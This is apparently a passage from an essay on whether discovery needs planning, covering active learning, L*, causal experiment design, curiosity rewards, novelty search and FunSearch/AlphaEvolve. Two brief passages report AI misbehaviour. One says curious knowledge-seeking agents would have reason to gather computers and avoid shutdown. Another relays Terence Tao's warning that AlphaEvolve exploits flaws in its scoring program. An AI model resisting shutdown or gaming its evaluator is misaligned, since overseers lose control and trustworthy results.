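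To get this saving, the chemist has to let each result determine the next test, not just choose the samples. Golovin and Krause (2010) show in *Adaptive Submodularity* that if the chemist fixes the order of the tests in advance, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of possible thresholds. With halving, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Golovin and Krause also describe a way to choose questions while keeping the guarantees that come with random data. The chemist collects 1,000 random samples, then repeatedly tests the one in the middle of the remaining range. After ten tests, the chemist can infer the colours of the other 990, and so has the same 1,000 labelled samples as a passive learner would.

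Halving works because every result shows which way to go. If the dye turned red only within a band 0.001 wide, nearly every test would be clear and give no direction. Testing in small steps along the scale would take about 500 tests on average, and testing at random about 1,000. So choosing its tests gives a learner little advantage when it is looking for something rare and the failed tests don't show which way to go.

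### Learning a machine by pressing its buttons

Choice can help even more when a learner has to work out a hidden mechanism. For example, a sealed box might have two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp. The box contains a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each press moves the machine from one state to another, and the lamp is on in some states and off in others.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, a procedure for working out how such a machine behaves. As *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) explains, the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the lamp is on after a certain sequence of presses, starting from a reset. An equivalence query proposes a complete description of the machine, and the teacher accepts it or gives a sequence of presses for which the description is wrong.

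The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through a machine with four states, but three are enough to show how L\* works. Suppose that pressing *a* does nothing and that the lamp is on after 2, 5, 8, 11, ... presses of *b*.

1. The learner tries no presses, then *a*, then *b*. The lamp is off each time, so the learner proposes a machine with one state and a lamp that never lights. The teacher answers with the counterexample *bb*.
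2. The proposal had treated "no presses" and "*b*" as the same state. But one more *b* lights the lamp in the second case and not in the first, so they must be different states. From now on, the learner compares states by whether the lamp is on now and whether it is on after one more *b*.
3. The learner checks where each button leads. Pressing *a* never changes anything. Pressing *b* twice produces a pattern that matches neither known state, so the learner adds a third.
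4. A third *b* leads back to the pattern of the starting state. Every button now leads from a known state to a known state, so the learner proposes this machine, and the teacher accepts it.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more *b* |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | off |
| *b* | off | on |
| *bb* | on | off |

This takes ten membership queries and two proposals. For a machine with $m$ states and $k$ buttons, the Oxford notes show that L\* needs at most $m$ proposals and about

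$$m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 n$$

membership queries, where $n$ is the length of the longest counterexample. A machine with 100 states and two buttons would take at most 100 proposals and about 31,000 membership queries if no counterexample were longer than 1,000 presses. There are more than $10^{200}$ such machines, so no learner could work through a list of them.

The states also fit the definition of a concept, because each one groups together all the sequences of presses after which the lamp will behave the same way whatever is pressed next, and it supports predictions about the lamp. In the example, the learner arrives at something like "one more than a multiple of three", although nobody gave it the idea of counting. L\* follows a fixed procedure and forms no intermediate aims, but its designer had to assume that the box has a finite number of states.

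A learner that cannot choose its inputs is much worse off. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. His proof left open whether a learner could do well with a larger automaton or some other kind of description.

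Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that a fast method for learning finite automata from examples would break the RSA encryption system, which largely rules out such a method. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, and even if its predictions only have to be slightly better than guesses. They compare the learner to an eavesdropper. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of messages and encrypted versions as she likes. Each pair is an example of correct decryption, so if she could learn efficiently from such examples, she could read other people's messages.

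Their result assumes that the encryption is hard to break, and it concerns the hardest automata. Many others are easy to learn from examples. But where the result applies, it applies to every fast learner, including one that plans its thoughts very well. The examples contain enough information, but extracting it takes too long, and planning over thoughts cannot make up for being unable to ask questions. An eavesdropper would have a much easier task if she could get the key's owner to decrypt any message she chose, and the buttons give the learner roughly that ability.

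L\* also depends on a teacher who can check a whole theory and point out a mistake, and nature provides no such teacher. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) reports that no efficient method works with only one of the two kinds of question. But if the learner needs only an approximate answer, it can replace the teacher's check by testing its theory on random examples until one contradicts it. Engineers who use such methods to analyse software compare the proposed machine with the real one on a set of test sequences. The best learner in this setting therefore chooses some of its observations and makes others without choosing them.

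### Telling cause from effect

In the examples so far, the passive learner's data contained the answer, and the difficulty was having enough data or computation to find it. When the question is about causes, passive observation may not be enough even with unlimited data and computation.

Suppose two gauges on a machine each read high half the time and agree 80% of the time. Gauge A may drive gauge B, which copies it 80% of the time, or B may drive A in the same way. Either way, both gauges read high 40% of the time, both read low 40% of the time, and each kind of disagreement occurs 10% of the time, so no number of readings can show which gauge drives the other. An experimenter can find out by setting gauge A with a coin toss. The gauges will still agree 80% of the time if A drives B, but only 50% of the time if B drives A, because the coin now decides what A reads.

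With three or more variables, observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the example of two variables that are unrelated to each other but both related to a third. If there are no hidden causes, the third must be their common effect. But when every variable is directly connected to every other, observation reveals none of the directions.

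Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments would then be enough. If an experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, $N$ variables take $N-1$ experiments in the worst case. Adapting later experiments to earlier results cannot lower this number. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, the worst case is

$$\log_2(N) + 1$$

(rounded down when $N$ is not a power of two). For each pair of variables, some experiment has to randomise one and leave the other alone. Randomising both reveals nothing about the connection between them.

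With eight variables, the experimenter can number them from 0 to 7 in binary, as 000, 001, 010 and so on to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other. Variable 111 is randomised every time, which hides any causes it has, so the experimenter also has to observe the system once without interfering. This takes four rounds of data instead of seven, and with 1,024 variables it would take 11 instead of 1,023.

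An experimenter can write out this whole schedule before collecting any data. So although the learner needs experiments, it doesn't have to plan them. A technician could follow the schedule and give the learner the results.

The theorem assumes that nothing outside the list affects more than one of the variables, that no effect feeds back on its own cause, and that there are enough data to detect every connection. It also assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables, which is often the harder part of a discovery. An experiment can show how known quantities are connected, but a seventeenth-century experimenter could not have randomised temperature separately from heat, because the two had not yet been clearly distinguished.

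### Scoring an experiment

When there is no ready-made schedule, a learner needs some way to compare possible experiments. The standard measure is expected information gain, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define as the expected fall in uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is what the learner is trying to learn, $\xi$ is an experiment, and $y$ is its result. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The learner has not yet seen the result, so it averages over the results it considers possible.

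If eight rules are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. A question that separates four of them from the other four has an expected information gain of one bit. A question that separates one from the other seven has an expected gain of about 0.54 bits. It might identify the rule at once, but probably won't. Tossing a fair coin has an expected gain of zero, because the result doesn't depend on the rule.

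The formula covers only the hypotheses the learner already has. Suppose the hidden rule is again "one less than a multiple of 4", and a program that considers only "odd numbers" and "odd primes" asks about 9. The answer is no, so all the weight goes to "odd primes". Every further question now has an expected gain of zero, so the program has no reason to ask about 5, which would show that its remaining rule is wrong.

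A planner with only the same two rules would stop at the same point even if it looked a hundred questions ahead. A passive learner that kept receiving random numbers from the sequence would do better, because it would soon receive 15, which isn't prime. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Someone looking for a new concept therefore has good reason to make some observations at random, or to test a theory even when it has no rival.

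### When looking one step ahead is enough

Learners that use expected information gain usually choose experiments greedily. They pick the experiment with the highest expected gain, run it, update their beliefs and repeat. *Step-DAD* (2025) criticises this approach as short-sighted because it ignores how one experiment affects the value of later ones. How much this matters depends on the problem.

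Golovin and Krause identified a large class of problems in which planning ahead matters little. They call the property these problems share adaptive submodularity. It is a kind of diminishing returns, in which the expected benefit of a given test never rises as the learner sees more results. For example, a new sensor covers less new ground if there are already several nearby.

If a problem has this property, and no test is expected to do harm, the greedy rule achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible plan with the same number of tests, and it may do much better.

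Ruling out hypotheses also has diminishing returns, since a test cannot eliminate a hypothesis that an earlier test has already eliminated. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give a bound for this case. If the results contain no errors and the least likely hypothesis has probability $p$, the greedy rule needs on average at most

$$\ln(1/p) + 1$$

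times as many tests as the best plan. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about eight.

A laboratory may be unable to afford eight times as many experiments. But a real planner cannot be guaranteed to do much better, because finding a plan that is certain to beat this kind of bound by a wide margin is NP-hard. A planner may therefore be unable to find the best plan in a reasonable time, though it can still do better on problems whose structure it recognises.

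### When the first step reveals nothing

The greedy rule can fail badly when tests are useful only in combination. Golovin, Krause and Ray constructed such a problem, which is easier to follow as a story about a laboratory.

A biologist has to identify which of 1,024 strains of bacteria is in a sample. The strains are equally likely, and each has its own ten-digit binary number. A machine can read any one of the ten digits, but there is a 50% chance that someone wired it backwards and it reports every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A calibration test shows which way the machine is wired. The biologist can also use a separate kit to test for one strain at a time.

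The biologist can identify the strain in 11 tests by calibrating the machine and then reading the ten digits. But suppose the biologist is greedy and always picks the test with the highest expected information gain about the strain. Calibration has zero gain because the wiring is unrelated to the strain. Reading a digit before calibration also has zero gain, because a 1 is equally likely to mean 0. Testing for a single strain has a gain of about a hundredth of a bit, so the greedy biologist does that. After a negative result, testing for another single strain still has the highest gain, so the biologist tests the strains one by one and needs about 512 tests on average.

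This is the clearest argument for planning in the theory of experiments. Calibrating the machine is instrumental planning because it is useful only for what it makes possible later. Much of science works this way. Regnault learned little about any particular substance by comparing thermometers, but his comparisons made later measurements more reliable.

However, a different score would also solve the problem. If the biologist counts information about the wiring as well as the strain, calibration provides one bit, as does each digit. The greedy rule then finishes in 11 tests without foresight.

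Valuing all information equally can also waste tests. Golovin, Krause and Ray describe a case with many hypotheses, each with its own test, in which the learner only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true. That hypothesis's test would settle the question, but a learner that values all information equally is no more likely to choose it than any other. With 1,000 hypotheses, it could take about 500 tests on average.

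Their solution was a better score. They drew a line between every two hypotheses that would lead to different final answers, and scored each test by how many lines it was expected to cut by ruling out the hypothesis at either end. This score has diminishing returns, so a greedy rule that uses it comes with a guarantee, and it handles both of the problem cases. In the laboratory, calibration scores well because it halves the number of combinations of strain and wiring. People had to build this foresight into the score.

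No score works for every problem. Golovin and Krause also describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of tests encode the location of a prize in a complicated way. The best plan finds the prize quickly, but no fast algorithm can come close to that plan in general unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. The greedy rule fails on problems like these, and so would any realistic planner.

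Planning has a clearer advantage when an experiment changes what the learner can do next. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) simulates a vehicle that takes two measurements to locate the source of a drifting pollution plume. The greedy rule sends the vehicle left toward the plume to get information immediately. The wind then carries the plume to the right, and the vehicle has to chase it. A planner usually sends the vehicle to the right for the first measurement, so that it will be in the best place for the second. With a penalty for movement, the planner averaged a score of 0.15 over 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.07 for the greedy rule.

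Both methods found useful information, but the planner did so more efficiently. This supports the claim that discovery requires planning in practice more than the claim that it requires planning in principle. The two-step problem is also much smaller than a research programme, in which a team might spend years building an instrument before measuring anything.

Designers can also move the planning into training. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes training a neural network to choose experiments that maximise the information from the whole series rather than from the next experiment alone. After training, the network receives the results so far and outputs the next experiment. It may behave as if it looks ahead without comparing possible futures when it chooses. An observer could not tell from its choices alone whether it was planning.

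### Curiosity as a long-run reward

A learner with no question to answer still needs a reason to look at one thing rather than another, so researchers often give it a curiosity reward. The simplest kind rewards surprise, measured by how badly the learner predicted what it saw.

This reward has a well-known flaw called the noisy-television problem. Suppose a learner can watch either a pendulum or a television that shows random digits from 0 to 9. The pendulum is surprising at first but becomes predictable. Nobody can predict the digits, so each one provides about 3.3 bits of surprise, however long the learner watches. A learner rewarded for surprise will therefore leave the pendulum and watch the television forever.

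In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead. If the learner's prediction error falls from 3 bits to 1 as it studies the pendulum, it gets a reward of 2. Its error on the television never falls, so it gets no reward for watching it. Once the learner has understood the pendulum, that reward stops too, and the learner moves on. AI-Newton's formula for choosing which experiment to analyse works on a similar principle.

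Rewarding progress can also fail, because a subject that takes a long time to yield anything looks at first like random noise. A learner that followed recent progress might have dropped the project with the rat neurons before anyone noticed the patterns in the bursts. To stay with such a subject, a learner must either expect later progress or follow a rule that makes it persist regardless.

Laurent Orseau designed knowledge-seeking agents, which try to maximise how much they learn over their whole lifetime. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent tries to make observations it considers improbable, so it gets distracted by noise, like the learner with the television. An information-seeking agent maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in. It gains nothing from watching tosses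 of a coin it knows is fair, even though it can't predict them. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two kinds behave identically in a world without chance.

Most agents that learn by acting have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know to earn rewards. Knowledge-seeking agents don't have to, because they are rewarded for exploring, and this makes them better at learning about their surroundings. But they consider every world that a computer could simulate, much as Solomonoff's learner considers every program, so no machine could run such an agent exactly.

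These agents plan over the world, even though their only goal is information. Such an agent would spend a year building a telescope if it expected to learn enough from it. It would also have a reason to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off, since both affect how much it will learn. A curious system's goals are therefore not confined to its own computation. The pendulum learner's curiosity is much more limited if it responds only to progress it has just made, because it then has no reason to influence its future.

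### Learning to experiment by watching others

If experiments are necessary, perhaps only a learner that has experimented can understand causes. Duraisamy (2025) argues for something close to this in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*. Duraisamy accepts that larger models can master any pattern in their training data, but holds that this teaches them only about correlations. On this view, knowledge of what happens when someone disturbs a system "cannot be passively observed in static data", so an AI has to acquire it by interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model.

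*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system could learn to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. It compares this to learning to be a scientist by reading a textbook.

Lampinen and colleagues' simplest task involved five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed from one round to the next. An expert program first changed each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the expert's actions, but the network did not change any variables itself during training.

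D never affected E in the training rounds, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was an important influence on E. The network ran the experiments, detected the new connection and used it to get results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler ones, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value.

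A harder version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered in each round. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of a game in which a player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns a reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then discover that the third property earned the reward in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

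These results count against the strong form of Duraisamy's claim. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the data in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone only reads them. A system trained on text has access to millions of such records, with explanations of what they mean. But the network still had to intervene when it faced a new set of connections, and further tests confirmed that observation alone was not enough. Text can teach a learner how to experiment, but when a new question needs an experiment that nobody has run, someone still has to run it.

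The tasks were also very small, with variables already labelled, only a few possible actions, and a basic strategy of trying everything once. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can still be much more effective, and they expect systems with active training to be more robust. ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, is a harder test of the same ability.

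The results also don't show that planning is unnecessary. The expert that produced the training data used what it had found to plan its final move. To match those moves in new situations, the network had to learn either to plan or to do something that works as well. So a model trained passively, only to predict records of research, may still end up able to choose experiments and act on the results.

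## Can variation and selection find new ideas without looking ahead?

Scoring possible experiments with a formula involves looking one step ahead, but natural selection works without any foresight. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that helped. Nothing in this process represents a wing before wings exist, yet it produced wings, eyes and the brains of every animal that plans. Psychologists and computer scientists have long asked whether new ideas could arise in a similar way.

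### Evolution

Mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943 with bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and then exposed them all to the virus. Most cultures had few or no survivors, but a few had dozens or more. If the virus had made some bacteria resistant, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. The cultures with many survivors were those in which a resistant mutant had appeared by chance before the virus was added, and had multiplied.

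Undirected changes can achieve a lot if they accumulate. Suppose a program is looking for a particular string of twelve symbols in the earlier example's language of twenty symbols. If it tries whole strings, it may need four million billion attempts. If it changes one symbol at a time and keeps any change that makes more of the string correct, it needs at most 228, because each of the twelve places has nineteen alternatives.

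Evolution has no target to compare organisms with, so a change usually persists only if it is useful, or at least harmless, when it appears. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm or helped them attract mates long before any of them flew.

Evolution also reuses what it produces. Flies and mice have very different eyes, but they share a gene that starts eye development. When biologists switched on the mouse version in a fly's leg, the leg grew fly eye tissue. The gene works a little like a command in DreamCoder's library, since a short signal sets off a long sequence of steps. It shows that a process without foresight can produce reusable parts, although the gene isn't a concept, because no one thinks with it.

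Evolution is therefore good evidence that invention does not, in principle, need planning. It is much weaker evidence that invention without planning can be efficient, since evolution has had more than three billion years and enormous populations.

### Campbell's theory of blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought is a process of blind variation and selective retention. According to Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), Campbell believed that every real increase in knowledge depends on such a process. The process needs ways to produce variations, select among them consistently, and preserve the ones selected. Campbell called the variations blind because new knowledge has to come from "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience".

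This theory allows for planning. Cziko gives the example of a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. He can feel his way along the walls and risk falling down the stairs, or he can use a cane. The cane makes his trials easier and safer, but he still has to tap without knowing what he will find. Campbell considers thinking another such shortcut. Someone who wants to fit a piano into a living room can imagine several arrangements and reject most of them without moving anything.

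In Campbell's view, a planner carries out trials in imagination, using knowledge from earlier trials. Where that knowledge runs out, the planner has to guess. Campbell therefore claims that planning cannot be the original source of new knowledge, though it could still be very useful.

### Are scientists' guesses blind?

Many critics object that scientists do not guess blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, returns to Kekulé and the benzene ring. Kekulé knew a lot about chemistry and how benzene behaves. That knowledge made some ideas more likely to occur to him than others, and he also used it to judge them. In evolution, by contrast, what makes a mutation useful does not influence whether it occurs.

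Kronfeldner separates three meanings of "blind". Variation is random if all variants are equally likely, which isn't true even of mutations. It is undirected if being useful doesn't make a variant more likely to arise, which is what biologists mean by "blind". It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Scientists' guesses are often unjustified, but Kronfeldner argues that they are directed.

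Campbell's defenders accept that knowledge guides guesses. To reconcile this with his theory, they argue, among other things, that ideas can fail, so people still have to select among them. Kronfeldner agrees but finds the point trivial, because it does not explain where good guesses come from.

Another reply is that the guiding knowledge came from earlier rounds of blind trial and selection. Campbell accepted that most hypotheses are "wise", but thought that the wisdom already gained could not explain a further advance. Kronfeldner answers that earlier rounds explain why Kekulé had his knowledge, but not how it steered his next guess. Giraffes are also the product of many rounds of selection, but the trees around them do not steer their mutations.

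The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the blind part is unconscious, with ideas colliding at random and only the promising combinations reaching awareness. Kronfeldner points out that evidence for the discarded combinations is hard to get. She also cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues on why people suddenly solve a problem after a break. If ideas were combining unconsciously, a longer break should help, but it didn't. People were more likely to find the answer if they had got properly stuck before the break and then came across a clue by chance during it.

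Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defends Campbell by making blindness a matter of degree. Let $p$ be how readily an idea comes to mind, $u$ how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ how well the thinker knew its usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea's creativity is then

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

and the degree to which the thinker could see where they were going, which Simonton calls sightedness, is $s = puv$. If $p$ and $v$ are both 0.5 and the idea is fully useful, $c$ and $s$ are both 0.25, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA fit together, he knew that one of four combinations would work, which makes $v$ about 0.25 for each.

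By this definition, an idea can't be creative if its inventor was sure it would work. Creativity therefore needs blindness by definition, which Simonton presents as a strength of the theory. But even a good planner is partly blind in this sense. Seidel searched deliberately for the gap in Cauchy's proof, but he didn't know which of his guesses would be right. So Campbell's theory is plausible if "blind" means "unsure", but then it can't settle whether discovery needs a planner.

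Kronfeldner's objection can't settle that either, because a guess can be guided without being planned, as DreamCoder's neural network shows.

### When a goal gets in the way

Campbell also saw that guidance can mislead. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes his comments on the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. The program kept any step that made an expression more similar to the theorem it was trying to prove. This greatly reduced the search, but Campbell noted that the program would miss roundabout proofs, in which the expression first has to become less similar.

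In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each network by how close the robot ends up to the exit, then makes small random changes to the best-scoring networks. Their harder maze had a dead end near the exit. Robots that entered it scored well, but leaving it meant moving away from the exit, which lowered their score.

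Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit when it selects networks. It scores each network by how far the robot's final position $x$ is from the nearest positions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that other robots have reached:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The search keeps a record of past positions, so robots stop getting credit for reaching the dead end once enough of them have been there. To keep scoring well, they have to reach new parts of the maze.

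Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 attempts per run. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, selecting for closeness to the exit in three, and choosing networks at random in four. In an easier maze, novelty search and selecting for closeness succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and selecting for closeness needed about 56,000.

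Stanley draws a much broader conclusion from this and later work. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes his view that ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often look unrelated. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. Someone who keeps only what resembles the goal will throw such steps away. Stanley therefore recommends giving up the distant goal and looking for what is new or interesting.

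This seriously challenges the idea that discovery needs planning, but the maze tests something narrower. The method that failed only preferred whatever was closest to the exit at the time, which is not planning. Cziko describes a similar task that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave to animals and children, in which they had to move away from an object to get around a barrier. Chimpanzees, dogs and children worked out the detour, but chickens succeeded only when they happened to run to a place from which they could see the way round. A robot with a map of the maze could also work out a detour, since a planner can accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

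But discoverers often don't know in advance which steps will lead to a discovery. Stanley's argument applies best to cases like Planck's, where the goal is too distant for anyone to predict those steps.

Novelty alone is also not enough in a large space. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside it, and novelty search rarely reached the exit. Lehman and Stanley had also defined "new" as a new final position. If they had counted every new pattern of wheel movements, most of the novelty would have been useless. Budd and Scarfe describe a definition of open-ended search, from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind, that is meant to exclude empty novelty. The products must keep surprising an observer, but someone who has seen more of the earlier products must be able to predict later ones better. The random digits on the noisy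 television would fail the second condition.

Stanley's other main example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated the brightness of every point. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the site produced variations on them. Visitors could also start from a picture someone else had published. Stanley started from another user's picture of an alien's face, noticed after a while that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and ended up with a car. If he had been trying to breed a car, he would have had no reason to start with a face.

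Brian Woolley and Stanley later took pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had found and used them as targets. The program now selected whatever looked most like the target. It usually failed to reproduce the pictures, even with far more generations than the visitors had needed.

Picbreeder is better evidence against distant objectives than against planning agents, because people made every selection. They used their taste to decide which pictures were worth continuing, and a program that rewarded only novelty would have lacked that taste.

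The networks behind these pictures may contain something closer to a concept than the pictures do. Akarsh Kumar, Stanley and colleagues (2025) compared a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with a network trained in the ordinary way to draw the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single connection could open the mouth or make an eye wink. Similar changes to the other network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. So two searches can produce the same object even though only one finds reusable parts. Budd and Scarfe take this as a sign that creativity depends on the path to an idea as well as the freedom to explore.

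### Generation, selection and accumulation

People's taste in pictures is one example of what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls discernment. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes argues that progress requires generating ideas or variants, selecting the better ones, and building new variants on earlier successes without limit. Evolution and science both involve all three.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to select ideas. One is to test them against new evidence from outside, as evolution tests organisms by whether they survive. The other is to judge whether they are plausible, elegant and consistent with what the thinker already knows. If a group of mathematicians spent a month locked in a building with only pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, even without experiments or computers to test their ideas. Their judgement would also improve without outside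 feedback.

Most research selects ideas using both outside evidence and discernment. Byrnes compares outside evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because researchers need a sense of what is plausible to decide which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some scientists have made far more progress than others with the same amount of measurement. Planck, for instance, got more out of other people's infrared measurements than anyone else. Evolution works without discernment, but Byrnes thinks it can do so only where a huge number of failures is tolerable.

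If this is right, variation and selection can work without foresight only when trials take little time or effort. When each trial takes a year, somebody has to reject most ideas before testing them. Discernment differs from planning, since a person can recognise a good idea without having worked towards it. But a researcher who uses discernment to decide which evidence is worth gathering has started to plan.

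Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could generate ideas, and chatbots could often judge whether an idea was plausible. But rejecting a bad idea did not change a model's stored knowledge, whereas a scientific community rewrites its textbooks. At the time, AI systems had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjectures on their own, but they have since done so.

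### Sutton on generative models

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, similarly divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention in a recorded talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026), crediting Campbell and Cziko among others. He argues that generative AI which has learned only from examples can do the first step but not the other two. It can copy good material from its training data or depart from that material at random, so its output can be good or new, but not both. If the model did produce something valuable by chance, it could not recognise the value, and the idea would be lost.

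Sutton and Byrnes disagree about what language models lack. Byrnes thinks a chatbot can evaluate ideas reasonably well, but its selections don't build up over time. A language model can read and criticise its own output, so Sutton's claim that training leaves it no way to evaluate at all seems too strong. But its judgements are much less reliable than a proof checker's, and nothing makes it keep the results.

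The claim that learning from examples can't yield anything both new and good is also doubtful. SciNet, for example, learned Copernicus's Sun-centred view, which was not in its training data, though its designers had helped. Sutton counts how well a theory explains the data as a kind of evaluation, and training a network to predict applies that test millions of times. He replies that ordinary training supplies variation only once, when it sets the network's connections to random starting values. That may limit what such training can find, but SciNet's result suggests that it doesn't rule out discovery.

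Sutton thinks several AI systems do make discoveries, including AlphaProof, which finds mathematical proofs, and the programming assistant Claude Code. Both use language models, as The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* points out. But a program checks the proofs, and the computer runs the code. So Sutton's argument is best read as a claim about a language model used alone, and it suggests adding an evaluator as a remedy.

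### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, tests that remedy in a simple form. A language model proposes short programs, and a fixed program scores them.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values, which makes 81 cards, and players look for three cards that match in a certain way. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features, there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a matching trio had 496.

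FunSearch prompted the model to write a function that gives each card a priority, rather than to list the cards directly. A fixed program went through the cards in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a trio. The size of the resulting collection was the function's score. FunSearch stored the functions that worked and gave the model two of the better ones as a basis for another version. It kept several separate populations so that one early success could not take over the search. After a very large number of attempts, it found a collection of 512 cards.

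AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method to longer programs and more capable models. The language model "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, measures the fitness of the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve's designers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

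AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first to beat 49 for complex numbers that can also be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

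An evaluator can therefore be enough to turn a language model into part of a discovery system, but only if the model sometimes proposes something worth selecting. If the model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, a proof checker will identify one after about a million attempts, but it can't help if the model never writes one. It also helps if the score gives partial credit. A collection of 500 cards scores better than one of 490, so the score can guide the search toward larger collections. A checker that only accepts or rejects whole proofs gives no such guidance until the first success.

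### Is an evaluator a goal?

Sutton says that in the important cases, evaluation comes from a clear objective that the system knows, and he wants people to share their goals with AI. Evolution shows that evaluation can also happen without a known objective, since it constantly evaluates organisms even though nothing in the process knows or represents an objective.

FunSearch is somewhere in between. Its users wrote their goal into the scoring program, which counts cards after each attempt and does not predict which function would lead to a better one later. So FunSearch as a whole selects for a result without planning how to reach it. AlphaEvolve is less clear-cut. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how its users also state the problem in words, which go into the model's instructions. The model can then work out which change to a program is likely to help, which is planning over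 thoughts, even if it lasts for only one proposal.

People still do much of the goal-setting. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has used the system extensively, warns that it is very good at finding flaws in the scoring program, such as rounding errors that make an impossible answer look correct. Because the scoring program has no foresight, its designers have to anticipate these exploits.

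### Better objects or new concepts?

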